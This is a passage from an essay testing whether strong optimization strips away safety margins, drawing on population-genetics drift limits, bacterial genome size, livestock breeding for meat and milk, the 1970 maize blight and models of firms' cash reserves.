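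Selection is slow even in large populations. In *Evolutions Are Stupid (But Work Anyway)*, Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about rationality and AI, gives two textbook approximations. A mutation with a fitness advantage of $s$ has a probability of about $2s$ of spreading, and if it does, it takes about $2\ln(N)/s$ generations to reach everyone in a population of size $N$. An advantage of 3%, which is large for a mutation, has a 6% chance of spreading and takes 768 generations to do so in a population of 100,000. By the same formulas, a mutation with an advantage of one part in a million would have to arise about 500,000 times to be expected to spread once. In a population of 100 million, it would then take about 37 million generations, or roughly 100,000 years for a bacterium that divides once a day.

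So natural selection optimizes well when the savings are large, but very poorly when they are tiny and the population is small. If removing a margin would save less than the drift barrier, the margin doesn't contradict the margin claim, since selection can hardly remove it. This may apply to the enormous excess of hexokinase in trout hearts if the enzyme takes very little to make. But weak selection can't explain most of the larger reserves. The eyes of surface-dwelling Mexican tetras account for at least 5% of their resting energy use, which is about 500 times the drift barrier in a population of 10,000.

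A margin below the barrier can still shrink or grow, because mutations keep arriving and their usual effect determines what happens to it. If they mostly break things, the margin decays, as happened with the human ability to make vitamin C. If they mostly add copies, it can grow without benefiting any organism.

### What it takes to carry a gene

Genes provide the best measurements of how small a saving selection can act on. A cell has to copy both the genes that the organism needs only in rare conditions, which are a safety margin, and the DNA that has no use at all, which is waste. *The bioenergetic costs of a gene* (Lynch and Marinov, 2015) measures a gene's energy requirements in ATP, the molecule that cells use to carry energy.

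Lynch's later chapter, *The Costs of Cellular Features* (2022), calculates that copying 1,000 bases of DNA takes a bacterium about 100,000 ATP and building the whole cell takes about 30 billion, so those bases use about three millionths of the cell's energy budget. In large animal cells, each base takes more energy because the DNA is wrapped around proteins and comes in two copies, but the budget is so much bigger that even 100,000 bases use only about a millionth of it. Dividing the drift barrier by the share of the budget that one base uses gives the length, in bases, of the longest useless insertion that selection would tend to miss.

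| Organism | Share of energy budget per base | Rough $N_e$ | Longest insertion below the barrier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free-living bacterium | 3 in a billion | 100 million | A few bases |
| Yeast-like cell | 1 in 10 billion | 1 million to 100 million | 100 to 10,000 bases |
| Invertebrate | 1 in 100 billion | 1 million | 100,000 bases |
| Vertebrate with a small population | 1 in 100 billion | 10,000 | 10 million bases |

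These figures cover only copying and packaging. A cell uses much more if it also makes protein from the gene. *Bioenergetics and the Evolution of Cellular Traits* (Schavemaker and Lynch, 2025) reports an estimate that duplicating a typical yeast gene uses about 47 millionths of the cell's budget, and that selection could act on a duplication of any yeast gene. The same is broadly true of the gut bacterium *E. coli*. In a roundworm and a small flowering plant, however, many genes could be duplicated without selection acting against the change.

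There is some evidence that large populations do evolve to save small amounts of energy. Proteins are chains of amino acids, and some amino acids take about six times as much energy to make as others. In *E. coli* and another bacterium, the amino acids in the proteins that cells make most take nearly 10% less energy to make, on average, than those in rarely made proteins. The difference is about 1% in yeast and 3% in a flour beetle. These smaller differences fit with weaker selection outside bacteria, although the beetle should have the smallest difference if population size were the whole explanation.

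The calculations assume that a trait using a millionth of the energy budget lowers fitness by about a millionth. Ilker and Hinczewski tested this assumption in models of growing organisms and found it accurate to within 15%. The fitness loss may be larger in living cells. When researchers made *E. coli* produce lactose-digesting proteins with no lactose present, growth slowed more than a proportional rule predicted, perhaps because the extra proteins interfered with other processes.

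The energy figures are in dispute. Martin (2026), in *Demand-only energetics at 120 ATP per glucose*, argues that Lynch's numbers would require *E. coli* to extract about 120 ATP per glucose molecule, which is thermodynamically impossible. *ATP requirements for growth reveal the bioenergetic impact of mitochondrial symbiosis* claims that the energy assumed for each amino acid is at least 84 times what *E. coli* actually needs to synthesize it. The comparison between organisms would hold even with an error of that size. If the figure for DNA were also 84 times too high, 1,000 useless bases would still use about 4 parts in 100 million of a bacterium's energy, which is above its drift barrier. In animals, selection would be even less able to remove such insertions.

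*E. coli* still keeps a large reserve of protein. Price, Wetmore and colleagues, in *A Comparison of the Costs and Benefits of Bacterial Gene Expression*, disabled genes one at a time and measured how the bacteria grew on glucose. Genes with no detectable benefit accounted for 31% of protein production, or about 22% after the team corrected for genes that can replace one another. The team proposes that at least 13% of the cell's protein is on standby in case conditions change.

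Drift can't explain such a large protein reserve in such a large population. Some of the protein may not be spare, because the experiment could miss any benefit below 5% per generation, a threshold millions of times the drift barrier. But most of the apparently unnecessary protein comes from genes that matter in other conditions. This is good evidence that selection protects the reserve, and under the margin claim, margins that selection protects can survive.

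### Does stronger selection remove more slack?

If capable optimizers use up unprotected margins, those margins should be scarcer where selection is stronger. Bacteria of the open ocean seem to show this. SAR11 bacteria supplied 27% of the bacterial marker genes in a large set of samples from the Sargasso Sea, according to *Natural variation in SAR11 marine bacterioplankton genomes inferred from metagenomic data*. They have some of the smallest genomes of any free-living bacteria. *Prochlorococcus*, which does about a tenth of the ocean's photosynthesis, also has a small genome. Under the *streamlining* theory, selection in enormous populations removed DNA that wasn't worth copying, especially because nutrients are scarce in the open ocean.

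*Phosphoproteomics reveals essential regulatory roles of phosphorylation in marine oligotrophic bacteria* notes that SAR11, *Prochlorococcus* and similar groups of marine bacteria have fewer of the components that switch genes on and off when conditions change. Some of these missing components look like a safety margin, but a cell may gain little from them in water that stays much the same all year.

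But *Prochlorococcus* may have lost its genes for a different reason. Zhang, Hellweger and Luo (2024), in *Genome reduction occurred in early Prochlorococcus with an unusually low effective population*, compared mutations that swap one amino acid for a chemically similar one with mutations that make a drastic, usually more harmful swap. They found unusually many drastic swaps in the descendants of the ancestor that lost most of the genes. In their simulations, such an excess appeared only when the effective population fell to between 10,000 and 100,000 or lower.

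Zhang and colleagues therefore think that drift caused most of the genome reduction, at a time when ice covered much of the Earth and survivors lived in small, isolated refuges. In a small population with little exchange of genes, slightly useful genes break by chance, and later mutations delete the remains. The evidence is indirect because the population lived hundreds of millions of years ago. But the streamlining theory has trouble explaining even modern populations. A major modern group of *Prochlorococcus* has an effective population of about 17 million, while several marine bacteria with larger genomes have more than 100 million. SAR11 may have a different history because it exchanges genes often.

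A wider comparison also goes against the simple prediction. In *The heterogeneous selection landscape of genome evolution in prokaryotes*, Kogay, Karamycheva and colleagues (2025) studied 791 groups of closely related microbes. They estimated the strength of selection from how rarely mutations that alter proteins had persisted, compared with mutations that leave proteins unchanged. Stronger selection went with larger genomes among bacteria, though the correlation was modest (0.28). Among archaea, a separate domain of single-celled organisms, it went with smaller genomes, and the correlation was stronger (−0.82), although there were only 19 archaeal groups.

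*The Evolution of Bacterial Genome Architecture* attributes the bacterial pattern to bacterial DNA undergoing more deletions than insertions. A gene therefore lasts only if selection keeps removing the cells that have lost it. Stronger selection can preserve genes with smaller benefits, which keeps the genome larger. Animals and plants gain surplus DNA more readily, so stronger selection makes their genomes smaller. Kogay and colleagues add that bacteria in varied environments may benefit from acquiring many new genes, while most archaea live in stable or extreme places where a small, specialized set is enough.

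Genome size is a poor test of the margin claim because it combines useful reserves with waste, and strong selection should preserve the reserves and remove the waste. Bacteria contain very few broken genes, while most genes in animals and plants have broken copies. The claim predicts this difference, but bacterial mutations also tend to delete DNA, which would remove broken genes even without selection. *Evolution of small prokaryotic genomes* lists further explanations for small genomes, including the loss of genes for repairing DNA.

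The ability to form spores would make a better test. Some bacteria survive starvation by turning into dormant spores, which takes a great deal of energy and brings no benefit while food lasts. *Evolutionary bioenergetics of sporulation* explains that when a lineage no longer needs spores, random mutations could destroy the ability in about 100 million generations, or selection could favour cells that delete the unused machinery. A deletion that saves three millionths of the energy budget would take about 12 million generations to spread through a population of 100 million, by the formula for spreading mutations. If lineages with large populations lose the ability sooner, and do so by first deleting the parts that use the most energy, that would be strong evidence that selection acts on such small savings.

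### Survivors and hindsight

Biologists can measure margins only in lineages that have survived, and those lineages may be a misleading sample. Suppose 1,000 species start with some reserve, and during a long calm period selection removes it in 900 of them. A catastrophe then kills 95% of the species without the reserve and 10% of those with it, leaving 45 without it and 90 with it. A biologist who studied the survivors would find the reserve in two-thirds of them and might conclude that selection usually keeps it, even though selection had removed it in 90% of the original species.

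This weakens the objection from biology, because a margin that is common today may be the result of a filter on whole lineages. But it could easily become an excuse for dismissing every surviving margin. And if selection works as before during the next calm period, only nine of the 90 species will still have the reserve when that period ends. So the filter can explain a common margin only if a catastrophe was fairly recent or if species lose the margin slowly.

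Biologists can separate the two explanations by measuring selection within a living population. If individuals with a smaller reserve now leave more descendants, even when the count includes bad years, selection is removing the reserve and a filter may be why it persists. The desert annuals that hold back more seeds than 30 years of weather records would justify may be an example, but the counts would have to include droughts rarer than any in those records.

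### Selection among groups and lineages

A filter that operates repeatedly is a form of selection. Lineages that keep a margin can outlast others and branch into new lineages that inherit the margin. The question is when this process is strong enough to oppose selection among individuals.

Scott Alexander's Slate Star Codex essay *Studies On Slack* makes a broad case for selection at a higher level. Alexander uses "slack" to mean relief from competition, which a margin can provide but is not the same as a margin. He imagines animals that could evolve eyes only by acquiring three parts in order. Each part increases an animal's food needs by 1%, and none is useful without the others. Animals with only the first part always lose under intense competition, but if competition is weak, some may survive long enough for their descendants to acquire the rest.

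If the extra food amounts to a 1% loss of fitness, the formula for drift implies that the first part would take over a population of 100 about 31% as often as a mutation with no effect. It would practically never take over a population of 10,000. A small, isolated population can therefore reach a design that a large one can't, though it is also more likely to lose useful traits by chance.

No individual can weaken competition for the whole species, so Alexander treats slack as a problem of group selection. His solution is a system with two layers. The outer layer has rules that bind members of the inner layer, and its success depends on how those members behave. In a body, any cell that divides without restraint will outgrow its neighbours, but bodies that allow this die of cancer. Selection among bodies has therefore favoured immune systems that attack tumours and genes that make damaged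 cells kill themselves. Foxes have no such rules, so they breed until they run out of rabbits.

Alexander also describes an experiment that shows what can happen without binding rules. Scientists divided insects into subpopulations and destroyed any subpopulation that grew too large, hoping that the insects would evolve to have fewer young, but they evolved to eat one another's young instead. Selection among groups limited the number of insects, but selection among individuals determined how that number was limited, and each insect could still have many offspring.

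A newer argument gives chance a more constructive role. According to *Fruit of Preterition* (2026), noise can make selection less short-sighted, because a trait that slightly handicaps individuals may survive long enough for its benefit to the lineage to appear. If the trait reduces an individual's fitness by $s$ and its absence would eventually reduce the lineage's fitness by $\delta w$, this can happen when

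$$\frac{1}{\delta w} \le N_e \le \frac{1}{s}.$$

The population has to be small enough for chance to outweigh the trait's handicap to individuals, but large enough for selection to act on its later benefit. With a handicap of one in 100,000 and a benefit of one in 1,000, the effective population would have to be between 1,000 and 100,000. The lineage's members would merely not yet have lost the trait when it became useful, although to an observer the lineage would seem to have looked ahead.

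In the essay's example, a tribe can live in a garden, where it grows tenfold each generation but has a 1% chance of dying out, or on a heath, where it always grows by a factor of 1.1. The heath is safer and, as with the safer of the lean and padded types, has the higher geometric mean.

But if the two types shared one limited population, the garden type would gain on the other about ninefold every generation, and no plausible amount of noise would hide that. The inequality also leaves out who receives the benefit. If everyone in the population receives it, as with the bacteria's shared enzyme, the trait can spread only when whole populations replace others. If only carriers' descendants receive it, the benefit is already part of ordinary selection over many generations. Harmful mutations can also destroy the trait while its benefit is still too distant to matter.

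The essay describes the derivation as heuristic and says that dramatic cases seem uncommon in biology. It claims only that such effects can exist in principle. On that reading, it identifies a narrow range in which selection may fail to remove a useful margin, but gives no reason to expect most margins to fall within that range.

A simple model shows what selection among lineages would need in order to do more. Let $p$ be the share of lineages that have a margin. Lineages lose it at rate $u$ and never regain it, those without it have an extra extinction rate of $e$, and all lineages branch equally often. Then

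$$\frac{dp}{dt} = e\,p(1-p) - u\,p,$$

and the share settles at $1-u/e$ if $e$ is greater than $u$, and at zero otherwise. Suppose a lineage loses the margin once in a million years on average. If lacking it adds one extinction per lineage every 250,000 years, three-quarters of lineages will have the margin. If it adds only one every two million years, the margin will disappear.

Selection among lineages can maintain a margin that individuals would do better without, but only if lineages that lose the margin go extinct faster than other lineages lose it. Sexual reproduction may be an example, if asexual lineages rarely arise and soon die out. Selection within a species may then still be removing the margin while extinction keeps it common across the group of species.

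## Breeding: selection with an objective people choose

A farmer who breeds only from the highest-yielding cows relies on a population, heredity and many generations, as natural selection does, but chooses which trait to select for. Breeding is therefore the closest thing to a controlled test of the margin claim. If the claim is right, animals' reserves should shrink when people select for meat or milk alone, and recover when people select for reserves too.

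Natural selection still acts on farm animals, since an animal that dies young or never conceives leaves no offspring. But it protects their health and fertility less than it does in the wild. Rauw, Kanis and colleagues (1998), in *Undesirable side effects of selection for high production efficiency in farm animals*, note that farm animals must be reasonably healthy and fertile, but may not need a long reproductive life.

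### Old and modern chickens side by side

Broilers, chickens raised for meat, have changed faster than any other farm animal in this literature. Their feed has also improved, so Havenstein, Ferket and Qureshi (2003), in *Growth, livability, and feed conversion of 1957 versus 2001 broilers*, separated the effects of breeding from those of feed. They raised a strain preserved without selection since 1957 and a commercial strain from 2001, and gave each strain typical feed from each period. The table shows average weights at 42 days.

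| | 1957 feed | 2001 feed |
|---|---|---|
| 1957 strain | 539 g | 578 g |
| 2001 strain | 2,126 g | 2,672 g |

Genetic changes almost quadrupled the birds' weight even on the old feed, while modern feed added 39 grams to the old strain. On modern feed, the 2001 birds ate 1.62 kilograms of feed per kilogram of body weight, compared with 2.14 for the old strain.

Researchers at the University of Alberta later raised strains from 1957, 1978 and 2005 on the same modern diet and found a similar pattern, with growth increasing by more than 400% from the 1957 strain to the 2005 strain. Much of the extra weight is breast meat. According to *Impacts of genetic selection on satellite cell function in poultry*, breast muscle makes up about 9% of body mass at five weeks in a line unselected since the 1950s and nearly 18% in a modern commercial line.

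This seems to have harmed the birds' health. Rauw and colleagues describe an earlier experiment that compared the 1957 strain with a commercial strain from 1991. By 42 days, 9.7% of the commercial birds had died, against 2.2% of the 1957 strain. Abnormal cartilage in the shin bone affected 47.5% of the commercial birds and 1.2% of the 1957 strain. In the 2001 comparison, mortality was low in both strains but about twice as high in the modern one. Breeders had started to select for a wider range of traits by then, which may have helped, but the two experiments could also have differed in other ways.

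Rauw and colleagues report that selection for growth reduced the heart and lungs as a percentage of body weight, but larger chickens have proportionally smaller hearts anyway. In the Alberta data, heart weight rises roughly with the three-quarter power of body weight, so a bird five times as heavy would have a heart about a third smaller in proportion, even if selection had no effect on hearts beyond that of body size. After allowing for body size, the Alberta team found no significant difference in heart weight between the 1957 and 2005 strains.

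Ascites is better evidence of a lost reserve. In this disease, fluid collects in the abdomen, often alongside heart failure, when a bird can't get enough oxygen to its tissues. It used to occur at high altitudes, where the air is thin, but since about 1980 it has also killed broilers at sea level. *Managing broiler production challenges at high altitude* attributes this to muscles that outgrew the heart and lungs that supply them. A 2026 review, *The Impact of Cardiovascular Health and Welfare on Meat Quality*, adds that the lungs' blood vessels may be too small for the blood flow in susceptible birds. It also notes that fast growth doesn't inevitably cause heart failure.

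Infections directly test turkeys' reserves. Rauw and colleagues report that an outbreak of the bacterial disease erysipelas in a research flock killed 11.8% of turkeys from a line selected for weight and 1.6% of an unselected control line. When researchers exposed birds from these lines to another bacterium, 72.1% of the selected turkeys and 43.6% of the controls died. After exposure to Newcastle disease virus, 32.5% of the selected turkeys and 15.8% of the controls died.

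Broilers reach a slaughter weight of 2.2 kilograms in about five weeks, so selection for growth does little to favor hearts that would last for years. Farmers keep the parent birds alive long enough to breed by restricting their feed. Male turkeys have become so heavy that they injure the hens when they mate, but artificial insemination has allowed breeders to keep selecting for weight. In the wild, males that could no longer mate safely would have fathered fewer young, and the trend would have stopped.

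A slower-growing bird, bred for better welfare, would regain some of the reserve, but *Artificial selection for improved energy efficiency is reaching its limits* calculates that it would take 56 days to reach slaughter weight and need 27% more feed energy. A breeder paid only for cheap meat has a strong reason not to produce such a bird.

### Where the resources come from

Rauw and colleagues explain the side effects with what they call the Resource Allocation Theory. Whatever an animal spends on growth it can't spend on fighting infection, but its fitness is a product of several components, such as the number of litters and the size of each. In the simplest case, with resources $x$ and $y$ going to two components and a total supply of $R$,

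$$w = xy, \qquad x+y=R.$$

Fitness is highest when $x = y = R/2$ and falls to zero if either component gets nothing. If a breeder scores only $x$, selection favours moving resources out of $y$ until the animals can barely reproduce. Rauw and colleagues expect traits outside the breeding goal to lose resources first, which leaves less of a buffer against unexpected stress. Animal scientists worked out almost exactly this mechanism decades before it appeared in Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model.

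The theory also predicts stronger side effects where breeders select harder on fewer traits. Breeders selected broilers intensely and almost entirely for weight at a given age, and broilers show the clearest damage. In pigs and cattle, where selection was weaker and covered more traits, study results often conflict. This pattern fits the prediction, but the species differ in too many other ways for the comparison to confirm it.

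### Hens judged by the cage

Laying hens housed together may peck one another to death. A breeder who selects the best individual layers ignores what each hen does to her neighbours, and so can favour hens that lay well at their neighbours' expense. To avoid this, Muir (1996), in *Group selection for adaptation to multiple-hen cages*, selected whole families instead of individuals. He housed the daughters of each father together in one cage, then kept or rejected them as a group.

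| | Generation 2 | Generation 6 |
|---|---|---|
| Hens that died within a year | 68% | 8.8% |
| Average survival in the year | 169 days | 348 days |
| Eggs per hen per day | 0.52 | 0.68 |
| Eggs per hen housed | 91 | 237 |

Egg production per hen housed rose 2.6-fold, more because hens lived longer than because they laid faster. A hen that dies early lays fewer eggs, so selecting for the output of the whole cage also favors survival, even if nobody lists survival as an aim.

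Muir kept an unselected control line in single-bird cages, where 9.1% died. That is a good benchmark for mortality when no other bird can attack a hen, but it doesn't show how many unselected hens would have died in the shared cages by generation 6. Most of the improvement in survival had come by the third generation, faster than Muir expected, and better conditions may have contributed to it. Still, the selected hens in shared cages ended up with about the same mortality as the control hens housed alone.

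### How dairy cows lost fertility and began to regain it

Between 1964 and 2004, the average yearly milk yield of US Holsteins rose by 79%, from 6,309 to 11,324 kilograms, and the time cows took to conceive grew by about 30 days. Farms also changed a great deal over that period, so we can't tell from the national trend alone whether breeding was responsible.

From 1964, the University of Minnesota kept an unselected line of Holsteins as a control for a line it selected for milk, with both under the same management. Ma, Sonstegard and colleagues (2019), in *Genome changes due to artificial selection in U.S. Holstein cattle*, report that milk yield and fertility stayed level in the unselected line. In the selected line, milk yield rose and fertility fell. Both changes were nearly linear and matched the national trends.

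Part of the explanation may be a visible reserve, body fat. In the first weeks after calving, a high-yielding cow can't eat enough to supply her milk, so she draws on her fat. In data collected by Rauw and colleagues, cows giving more than 12,000 kilograms of milk lost nearly twice as much body condition in early lactation as cows giving less than 6,000. Ovulation tends to resume only after this energy deficit begins to shrink, and a large or long deficit can delay conception.

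Fertility is also easy to lose because it is hard to select for. The Council on Dairy Cattle Breeding, which runs the US genetic evaluations, puts the heritability of its main fertility trait at 2.9% in *Daughter Pregnancy Rate (DPR)* (2026). That is, inherited differences explain only 2.9% of the variation among cows. For milk yield the figure is usually between 20 and 35%. Suppose a breeder judges animals by a single record of their own. With the textbook formula that Rauw and colleagues give for side effects, the ratio of the fertility lost by selecting for milk to the fertility gained by selecting equally hard for fertility is

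$$\frac{h_M\,r}{h_F},$$

where $h_M^2$ and $h_F^2$ are the heritabilities of milk yield and fertility, and $r$ is the strength of the negative genetic correlation between them. With heritabilities of 25% and 2.9% and a correlation of 0.5, the ratio is about 1.5. A generation of selection for milk does more damage than a generation of selection for fertility can repair.

Breeders can improve these odds with more information, such as the records of a bull's many daughters or, more recently, DNA tests. UW–Madison Extension's *Cow fertility in the post-genomic era* reports that genomic data make fertility predictions about 50% more reliable than those based on the parents' averages.

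According to Ag Proud's *Genetic tools have reversed cow fertility decline*, the US national breeding index rewarded only production until 1994. It then added longevity, which fertile cows tend to have, and in 2003 it added fertility itself. Observed fertility stopped declining around 2000 and then recovered, while milk yields kept rising. Denmark, Finland and Sweden added fertility to their index in 1994, and *Variance components and correlations of female fertility traits in Chinese Holstein population* reports that the genetic fertility of Holstein bulls there has since increased.

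Australian Holsteins show how slowly a herd regains lost fertility. Morton (2023), in *Temporal trends in estimated breeding values for daughter fertility*, used records of 33 million calvings. On the Australian scale, where higher is better, the breed's average genetic fertility fell from 111 in 1980 to 102 in 2013. Morton estimates that this decline alone reduced the share of cows pregnant within six weeks of the start of breeding by 13 to 16 percentage points. Fertility was added to the index in 2004, but it kept falling among new bulls until those born in 2009. By 2022 the herd average had recovered only to 105.

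Throughout the decline, Australian farmers were removing cows that failed to conceive. This is close to natural selection, and in later generations it left the more fertile cows in the herd. But Morton found that it had a minimal effect compared with the choice of bulls. Selection for milk worked faster and outweighed it.

Adding a trait to an index doesn't guarantee that it improves. Suppose breeders know each animal's genetic merit accurately and give milk a weight of $w_M$ and fertility a weight of $w_F$, measured per standard deviation of genetic merit. Fertility then changes in proportion to

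$$w_F - r\,w_M.$$

If milk and fertility have an unfavorable correlation of 0.5, fertility keeps falling unless its weight is more than half that of milk. Fertility's direct weight in the main US index is now 2.1%, which is almost certainly too little to prevent a decline on its own. Selection for longevity and other traits that go with fertility probably provides much of the protection. The index for grazing herds gives fertility a weight of 5.6%.

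Better management also contributed to the US recovery. According to *Factors That Optimize Reproductive Efficiency in Dairy Herds*, observed pregnancy rates rose faster after 2000 than genetic merit did, partly because farmers adopted programmes that use hormones to time insemination. But in herds that managed all their cows alike, first-time mothers in the top quarter for genetic fertility still conceived 30 days sooner than those in the bottom quarter.

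In 2026 the Council on Dairy Cattle Breeding revised its estimates of the genetic trend in fertility. Its old model assumed that all farmers wait the same time after calving before they try to breed a cow again. The new one uses each herd's waiting period, and the estimated trend, which had been flat or downward, is now upward. The average score of young Holstein bulls rose from −0.60 to +0.67 without any change in the bulls. The old estimates had partly attributed the effects of farmers' decisions to bad genes. The correction concerns roughly the past 20 to 25 years, so it has little bearing on the earlier decline, and it doesn't affect the Minnesota comparison, where both lines were managed the same way. It suggests that fertility responded to its place in the index sooner than breeders had thought.

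### What else changes on a farm

The dairy decline probably didn't happen for the same reason that cavefish lost their eyes. Farm animals get food, veterinary care and protection from predators, which might lead them to lose reserves, but the unselected cows in the Minnesota herds had the same shelter for forty years and kept their fertility. Shelter does keep alive animals that selection has made fragile. Rauw and colleagues note that high-yielding Western cows can't maintain their production, health and fertility together in the heat, disease and poor feed of the tropics.

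Breeding is also much faster than most natural selection, and the speed itself can cause harm. A variant that raises milk yield may sit next to one that harms fertility on the same chromosome. Strong selection spreads both before the reshuffling of genes can separate them, an effect geneticists call hitchhiking. Ma and colleagues estimate that forty years of selection affected about 40% of the Holstein genome, including regions with 198 fertility genes and 67 immunity genes. In the regions with fertility genes, variants that increased milk yield were especially likely to reduce pregnancy rates, and the team attributes part of the decline in fertility to hitchhiking.

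If so, some of the cows' fertility was lost as a by-product of selection rather than in exchange for more milk, and slower selection might have preserved it. Both traits later rose together, which fits this reading, although better feeding may also have eased the trade-off. Selection hadn't eliminated any of the genetic variants that Ma and colleagues tracked, so breeders still had genetic variation to select from when they changed the index.

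Inbreeding is harder to rule out. A few popular bulls father enormous numbers of daughters, so relatives mate more often and calves are more likely to inherit two copies of a harmful variant. Modern Holsteins have less genetic variety than the unselected line in an important group of immunity genes. But the unselected line, as a separate research line, would have its own problems with inbreeding, and its fertility held steady. Inbreeding is also a poor explanation for the broilers' problems, because commercial broilers are crosses between different lines.

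Selection for milk, including the effect of hitchhiking, accounts for nearly all of the decline in fertility in the Minnesota herds. How much such selection usually reduces fertility is less certain. Among the selection experiments that Rauw and colleagues review, one with 20 Holsteins found that selected cows took 217 days to conceive and unselected cows 74. In a larger experiment with Jerseys, the figures were 110 and 99 days, and another with Holsteins found no significant difference. Nobody can say how much of the broilers' heart and leg problems selection caused, because the 1957 and 1991 strains came from different stock and some of the gap in deaths and lameness may predate the selection.

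### The maize crop of 1970

Breeding can also remove the variety among a crop's plants, which acts as a reserve for the crop as a whole. Seed companies produce hybrid maize by crossing two inbred lines, and they have to stop the mother plants from pollinating themselves. Workers used to do this by pulling off the tassels, which make the pollen. Then breeders found a type of cytoplasm (the part of the cell outside the nucleus, which plants inherit from the mother) that made plants male-sterile. This *Texas cytoplasm* saved a lot of labour, and by 1970 about 85 to 90% of US maize had it, including hybrids that otherwise differed from one another.

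Keeping some seed production on normal cytoplasm would have given some protection against any disease that attacked the Texas type. Southern corn leaf blight, a fungal disease, had long been a minor problem in the United States. Bruns (2017), in *Southern Corn Leaf Blight*, reports that a new race of the fungus appeared in the Philippines in 1961 and reached the Corn Belt in 1969. The following year it destroyed about 15% of the US crop, worth a billion dollars at the time. *Reconsidering the Lessons Learned from the 1970 Southern Corn Leaf Blight Epidemic* (2024) puts the loss at about 16%, or about $8 billion in today's money.

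UW–Madison Plant Pathology's *Yellow Leaf Blight of Corn* (2025) describes an earlier field test in which two researchers studying another leaf disease planted inbred maize with and without the Texas cytoplasm. The plants were otherwise genetically identical, but only those with the Texas cytoplasm were susceptible, which showed that the danger came from the shared cytoplasm rather than from inbreeding itself.

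Nearly the whole maize crop shared the weakness, but the blight destroyed a much smaller share of it. If maize with normal cytoplasm lost nothing, the vulnerable maize lost about 18% on average. *Mapping the 1970 corn blight* (Agricultural Biodiversity Weblog, 2012) uses county yields to show that losses were severe in the southeast and the southern Corn Belt, while harvests further north and west were normal or good.

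The epidemic lasted one year. Lines with normal cytoplasm still existed, so seed companies could return to them and pay people to pull tassels again. A wild population in which the Texas type had completely replaced the normal one would have needed a new mutation to recover.

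## Whether markets select firms that can survive shocks

Markets resemble natural selection more than breeding, because no one chooses which firms survive. A firm that runs out of money closes, whatever its managers were trying to achieve, so competition might favour firms with reserves much as natural selection favours animals with strong bones. But economists have long used this process to argue instead that the surviving firms will be those that maximize profit.

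### What competition removes

The economist Milton Friedman gave the best-known version of the argument in 1953. He argued that firms may decide by calculation, habit or chance, but they prosper and can expand when their decisions match those of a well-informed profit maximizer. Otherwise they lose resources and continue only if outsiders supply more. He concluded that economists can assume firms maximize profit, even if no manager tries to. If Friedman was right, a reserve that lowers expected profit should disappear along with the firms that keep it.

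Alchian (1950) argues in *Uncertainty, Evolution, and Economic Theory* that a firm's survival depends on "realized positive profits, not maximum profits." A firm only has to do better than its actual competitors, and it may do so by luck. Alchian imagines thousands of travellers leaving Chicago on randomly chosen roads, only one of which has petrol stations. Before long, the only travellers still moving are on that road, though they chose it by chance.

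Luck can keep a few firms going for a very long time. In an example Alchian takes from the mathematician Borel, two million Parisians pair off and toss coins once a second, eight hours a day. Each pair stops when the player who lost the first toss draws level. After ten years about a hundred pairs would still be playing, and after a thousand years about a dozen. A firm's age is therefore poor evidence that it keeps an adequate reserve.

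On Alchian's account, a firm can keep a costly safety margin as long as it still makes a profit and its competitors' costs aren't much lower. Alchian also doubted that a manager could use "maximize profit" as a guide when the future is uncertain. If one plan has a higher average profit and another has a smaller spread of outcomes, neither plan simply maximizes profit.

### A firm that pays out everything it can spare

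Dutta and Radner (1999), in *Profit Maximization and the Market Selection Hypothesis*, define profit maximization precisely and then test Friedman's argument. In their model, a firm's earnings vary randomly around a positive average and go into a cash reserve. The owner can pay out any part of the reserve at any time, and the firm fails if the reserve reaches zero. Profit is the expected sum of all payouts, with later payouts discounted. They count payouts rather than earnings because an owner who maximized earnings alone would never pay investors anything.

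Each dollar in the reserve lowers the risk of failure and so protects later payouts, but each additional dollar protects less than the one before. At some level, $b$, another dollar in the reserve is worth as much as a dollar paid to the owner. The best policy is to pay out nothing until the reserve reaches $b$, then pay out any excess.

Such a firm is certain to fail. Its reserve never rises above $b$, so a long enough run of losses can always empty it. The firm faces this risk again every time the reserve recovers, so such a run eventually happens. Dutta and Radner prove that the average time to failure is finite.

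The result also holds when the firm can choose how much risk to take, as long as extra capital brings diminishing returns. When its reserve is nearly empty, the firm picks projects as if it cared only about survival. When the reserve is full, it picks the projects with the highest average earnings, however risky they are.

Losses build up gradually in this model, whereas a shock can be sudden. *On the Optimal Dividend Problem for a Spectrally Negative Lévy Process* (Avram, Palmowski and Pistorius, 2007) studies an insurance company that may face large claims without warning. Ruin is again certain if the company pays out everything above a fixed level, although this policy isn't always the best when losses are sudden.

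When the average and variance of earnings never change, Dutta and Radner's proof gives exact figures. Let earnings have a yearly mean $m$ and variance $s$, and let $r$ be the discount rate. The equation

$$\frac{s}{2}x^2 + mx - r = 0$$

has one positive root, $\theta$, and one negative root, $-\lambda$. The best reserve is

$$b = \frac{2\ln(\lambda/\theta)}{\lambda+\theta},$$

and a firm that starts with a full reserve fails after an average of

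$$\frac{s}{2m^2}\left(e^{2mb/s}-1\right)-\frac{b}{m}$$

years. Suppose mean earnings are 1 a year, with a standard deviation of 2, so that $s = 4$. At a discount rate of 10%, $\theta$ is about 0.085 and $\lambda$ about 0.585, which gives a reserve of 5.7 years' mean earnings.

| Discount rate | Best reserve | Mean time to failure |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 3.6 | 6.5 years |
| 10% | 5.7 | 28 years |
| 5% | 8.4 | 121 years |
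| 2% | 12.2 | 893 years |

The firm's prospects are the same in every row, and only the owner's discount rate differs. An owner who discounts at 2% keeps a reserve about twice as large as one who discounts at 10%, and because the time to failure grows exponentially with the reserve, the firm lasts about 32 times as long.

The reserve up to $b$ is a protected margin, since losing it would lower expected discounted payouts. Anything above $b$ is unprotected, and the owner pays it out at once, as the margin claim predicts. Suppose the owner discounts at 10% and has a reserve of 5.7, which makes the firm worth 10. If the owner let the reserve grow to 8.4 before paying anything out, the firm would last 119 years on average instead of 28, but it would be worth only 8.9. A limit of 12.2 would extend its life to about 850 years and reduce its value to 6.6. An owner who maximizes discounted payouts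 gives up those extra years, because that objective protects survival only as far as the discount rate gives weight to the future.

### Why most survivors would not be maximizers

Some less profitable policies can keep a firm alive forever. Suppose its owner pays out a fixed amount $w$ each year, less than mean earnings. If the firm starts with a reserve of $y$, the probability that it never fails is

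$$1-e^{-2(m-w)y/s}.$$

With a starting reserve of 5.7, the firm has a 25% chance of lasting forever if it pays out 0.9 a year and a 76% chance if it pays out 0.5. The reserve tends to keep growing, so the risk of failure is mostly in the early years.

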